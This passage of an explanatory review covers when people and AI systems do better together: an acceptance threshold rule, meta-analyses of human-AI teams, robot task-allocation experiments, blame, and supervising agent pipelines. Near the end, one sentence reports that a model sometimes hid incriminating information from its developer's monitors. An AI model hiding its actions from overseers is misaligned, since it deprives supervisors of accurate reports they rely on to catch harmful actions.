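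The rule does not refer to how the machine works. The only thing a person needs to know about the machine is how likely it is to be right in the present case. Learning how it works is worthwhile only if that improves her estimate, or if she has another use for the knowledge, such as repairing the machine.

Misjudging the chance does harm only if it puts her estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. The table uses the same values as before, so doing the task herself is worth 0.6 on average.

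| Machine's real chance of being right | What she believes | What she does | What she gets on average | What she could have got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 99% | Accepts | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 90% | Accepts | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 70% | Does it herself | 0.6 | 0.9 |

When she chooses wrongly, she loses (1 + b) times the distance between the machine's real chance of being right and the threshold. With these values, she can lose at most 0.4 by rejecting an answer, if the machine is always right, and at most 1.6 by accepting one, if it is always wrong. Overtrust can therefore do more harm than undertrust here, and increasingly so as b rises.

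She can also misjudge her own accuracy. If she thinks she is right 90% of the time but is actually right 70% of the time, the threshold should be 0.6, and she will redo answers that she should accept. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) suggest in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that a similar mistake may explain why people in some experiments abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They may have correctly lowered their opinion of it without realising that they would do even worse.

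Bansal and colleagues assume that the person is equally accurate on every case and takes the machine's stated confidence as its true chance of being right. Under those assumptions, a person and a machine can perform better together when the machine is less accurate overall. The machine's accuracy doesn't matter on cases where its confidence is so low that the person will do them herself, so developers can give up accuracy there to gain it on cases where she will accept the machine's answer.

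They tested this by training systems to maximise what a simulated person who followed the rule would earn. On one invented dataset, a simple model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the team's earnings rose from 0.59 to 0.65 per case. But on four real datasets about credit, repeat offending and deaths in hospital, the new training lowered actual earnings. On two of these, earnings fell to exactly 0.5, what the person would have earned by doing every case herself. The training had apparently lowered the model's confidence so much that she would never accept its answers. A more exhaustive search on simplified data found better models in some cases, but the improvements on real data were tiny. The argument is sound in principle, but these tests don't show that it matters much in practice.

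### Whether two do better than one

A person and a machine working together can outperform either one alone only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the machine gets 90 of 100 cases right and the person gets 70. If the person is right about 8 of the machine's 10 mistakes, together they could get 98 right, but if she is wrong about all 10, they can't beat the machine's 90. Steyvers and Kumar explain that the bigger the gap in accuracy, the less their errors can overlap if the pair is to do better than either alone.

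She also has to know which 8 answers to change. To find out whether a disappointing team lacked potential or failed to use it, Steyvers and Kumar suggest recording the person's and the machine's separate answers and combining them with a statistical formula. If the formula is more accurate than either one alone, but the person working with the machine is not, she had the information she needed but relied on the machine at the wrong times.

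Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive g means the combination did better.

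| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better party alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | 0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as text or images | 0.19 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the human-AI team did worse than the stronger of the two working alone. Teams lost ground on decisions and gained on creative tasks, although the gain was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

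How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was stronger alone. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone identified fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

In over 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, the person had the final say. They suggest that someone who is better at a task is also better at noticing when the machine is wrong. This is plausible, but their analysis doesn't test it, and tasks that people do well may differ in other ways from tasks that AI does well. The comparison with the better party is also possible only after both have been measured separately. A hospital that hasn't done this doesn't know whether to leave its doctors or its AI in charge.

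An update by the same researchers finds the same pattern for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself and so could not show whether adding a person improved on its performance.

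In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference, but in the update, AI that gave an explanation improved people's results more than AI that didn't. This may only be because explanations made people agree more often with a stronger AI.

Neither review says much about the kind of teamwork Fitts had in mind, with each party doing a different part of the job. Only three of the earlier experiments divided the work in advance. Their combinations did slightly better than the stronger party alone, by 0.22, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss. In the update, experiments that divided the work had better results, but the researchers warn that those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

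### A robot that assigns the work

A machine may also be better than a person at deciding who does which part. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) asked 24 people to assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The team had to fetch and build eight kits of parts, and two workers couldn't use the same station at once. The robot could only fetch, and it was slower at this than most people. A rule that gave each job to the fastest worker would have left the robot idle, but having it fetch was still useful because it gave the people more time to build.

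Every participant worked under three arrangements. The robot's scheduling program always chose the order of the tasks, but the researchers varied who assigned them.

| Who assigned the tasks | Seconds to plan | Seconds to do the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| The person chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The person | 315 | 582 | 897 |

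The robot saved time mainly in planning, and people might have planned faster with practice. The researchers had expected participants to prefer sharing the decisions, but participants preferred to let the robot make all of them. One found planning for three workers "a headache". Another thought there was "something soul-sucking" about taking the thinking away from workers. The participants were volunteers recruited around a university. They had no job or status to lose and worked with the robot for a single session. Factory workers might feel differently after a year, and Wang and colleagues note that researchers have largely neglected how such teams develop over the long term.

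People who chose tasks for themselves took on about 12% more work than the robot would have given them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a human in the robot's place, people who shared the decisions gave themselves about 11% less work than the program would have. People may have been less willing to depend on a robot than on a human, or may not have known how best to use the robot.

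Ceding the decisions had a hidden drawback. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (2017), Gombolay, Bair and colleagues gave 20 new people a similar job, each under only one of the three arrangements. Everyone had three minutes to study the schedule. After about 200 seconds of work, the experimenter stopped the team without warning and asked what each member was doing and had already done. The researchers counted every task that people wrongly included or left out.

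| Who assigned the tasks | Average errors about current tasks | Average errors about past tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| The person and the robot | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| The person | 1.0 | 3.4 |

For current tasks, people made significantly fewer errors when they shared the decisions than when the robot made them all. For past tasks, only the difference between full control and no control was significant. Because each group had so few people, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

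The experiment ended with the questions, so it didn't test whether people who knew less would have struggled to take over. Earlier research by Endsley and Kaber, which Gombolay and colleagues summarise, suggests that they would. More automation improved performance while it worked, but people did much worse when it failed. A factory with an unreliable robot might therefore let workers choose some of their own tasks, even though this takes longer, so that they know enough to step in.

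People's satisfaction is a poor guide to this choice, because they preferred the arrangement under which they were least aware of the team's work. In a related experiment, busier people tended to be more satisfied with the team, although the researchers had made all the schedules about equally long. How people receive the machine's decisions also matters. Gombolay (2017) found that experts relied on a scheduling program more appropriately when it was in a physical robot than when it was on a computer, so a robot's body doesn't always mislead people.

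### Who gets the blame

The more a machine decides, the less responsible people may feel for the result. Kim and Hinds (2006) studied this in *Who Should I Blame?* after observing a delivery robot in a hospital. Their experiment varied how much a robot did by itself and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave a more autonomous robot more credit and more blame, and gave less of both to themselves and the other people involved. When the robot explained what it had done, they blamed the other people less but did not blame the robot less.

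Blaming a machine can be accurate, for example when its sensor fails and nobody could have known. But Lou and colleagues point out that an AI system can't be fully responsible for a decision, so it's unclear who is. Suppose a scheduling robot gives a tired worker a dangerous job and she is hurt. If the supervisor blames the robot, he may not ask why he approved the schedule or why nobody told the robot about her long shift. Someone who expects the machine to be blamed may also check its work less carefully, though Kim and Hinds measured only how people assigned blame.

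### When the machine is better at most of the job

If an AI system is better than a person at nearly every part of a task, decision experiments suggest that giving her the final decision on every case will usually make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can still justify keeping a person in charge. She may also know things that the system doesn't, such as what the client really wants. A team of software agents can do far more work than she could, so she has to decide which small part of it to examine.

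*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example from 2026, because AI agents did most of the review. The agents found 15,495 papers and judged from the titles and abstracts that 2,403 were worth reading. They read these in full, kept 420 and copied out the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of these three steps. They also had an agent from a different family of models check a larger sample, and it largely agreed with the original agents.

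Checking 30 papers can reveal a common mistake but will often miss a rare one. If the agents misread 2% of papers at random, a sample of 30 has about a 55% chance (0.98^30) of containing no misread papers, even though about 8 of the 420 would be misread. Vaccaro and colleagues call their checks small and warn that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement between two agents doesn't prove that either is right.

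The supervisor of such a system needs to know how its steps connect so that she can decide where to look for mistakes. If the agents wrongly reject a paper at the first step, no later step will recover it, and she won't find the mistake unless she samples the 13,000 or so rejected papers as well as the 420 included ones. Like the map of Kieras and Bovair's control panel, this knowledge doesn't require her to understand what happens inside each part, such as how a neural network processes an abstract.

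She also has to know which actions she can't reverse. Checking for a misread paper can wait until next week, but an agent that sends emails or deletes files needs her approval beforehand, which is level 5 on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale. Gombolay and colleagues cite a report that most teams in a later DARPA robotics contest worked similarly, with a supervisor approving a few actions at each step. Nobody can approve thousands of actions a day, so she has to reserve her approval for those that could do lasting harm. She can't always rely on an agent's own account of its work to identify them, since OpenAI found that its latest model could sometimes hide incriminating information from the company's monitors.

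The supervisor may also lose skill, because people who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it. If her chance of being right falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the threshold in the acceptance rule falls from 0.8 to 0.6. She should then accept answers that she would once have been right to reject, and she will also be worse at recognising mistakes. The experiments in the two reviews provide little evidence on this, because they seldom follow people for long enough. As a precaution, she can do a random sample of cases herself before seeing the agent's answers. This keeps her in practice, and once the correct answers are known, she can compare both sets of answers with them to estimate the two chances that the rule requires.
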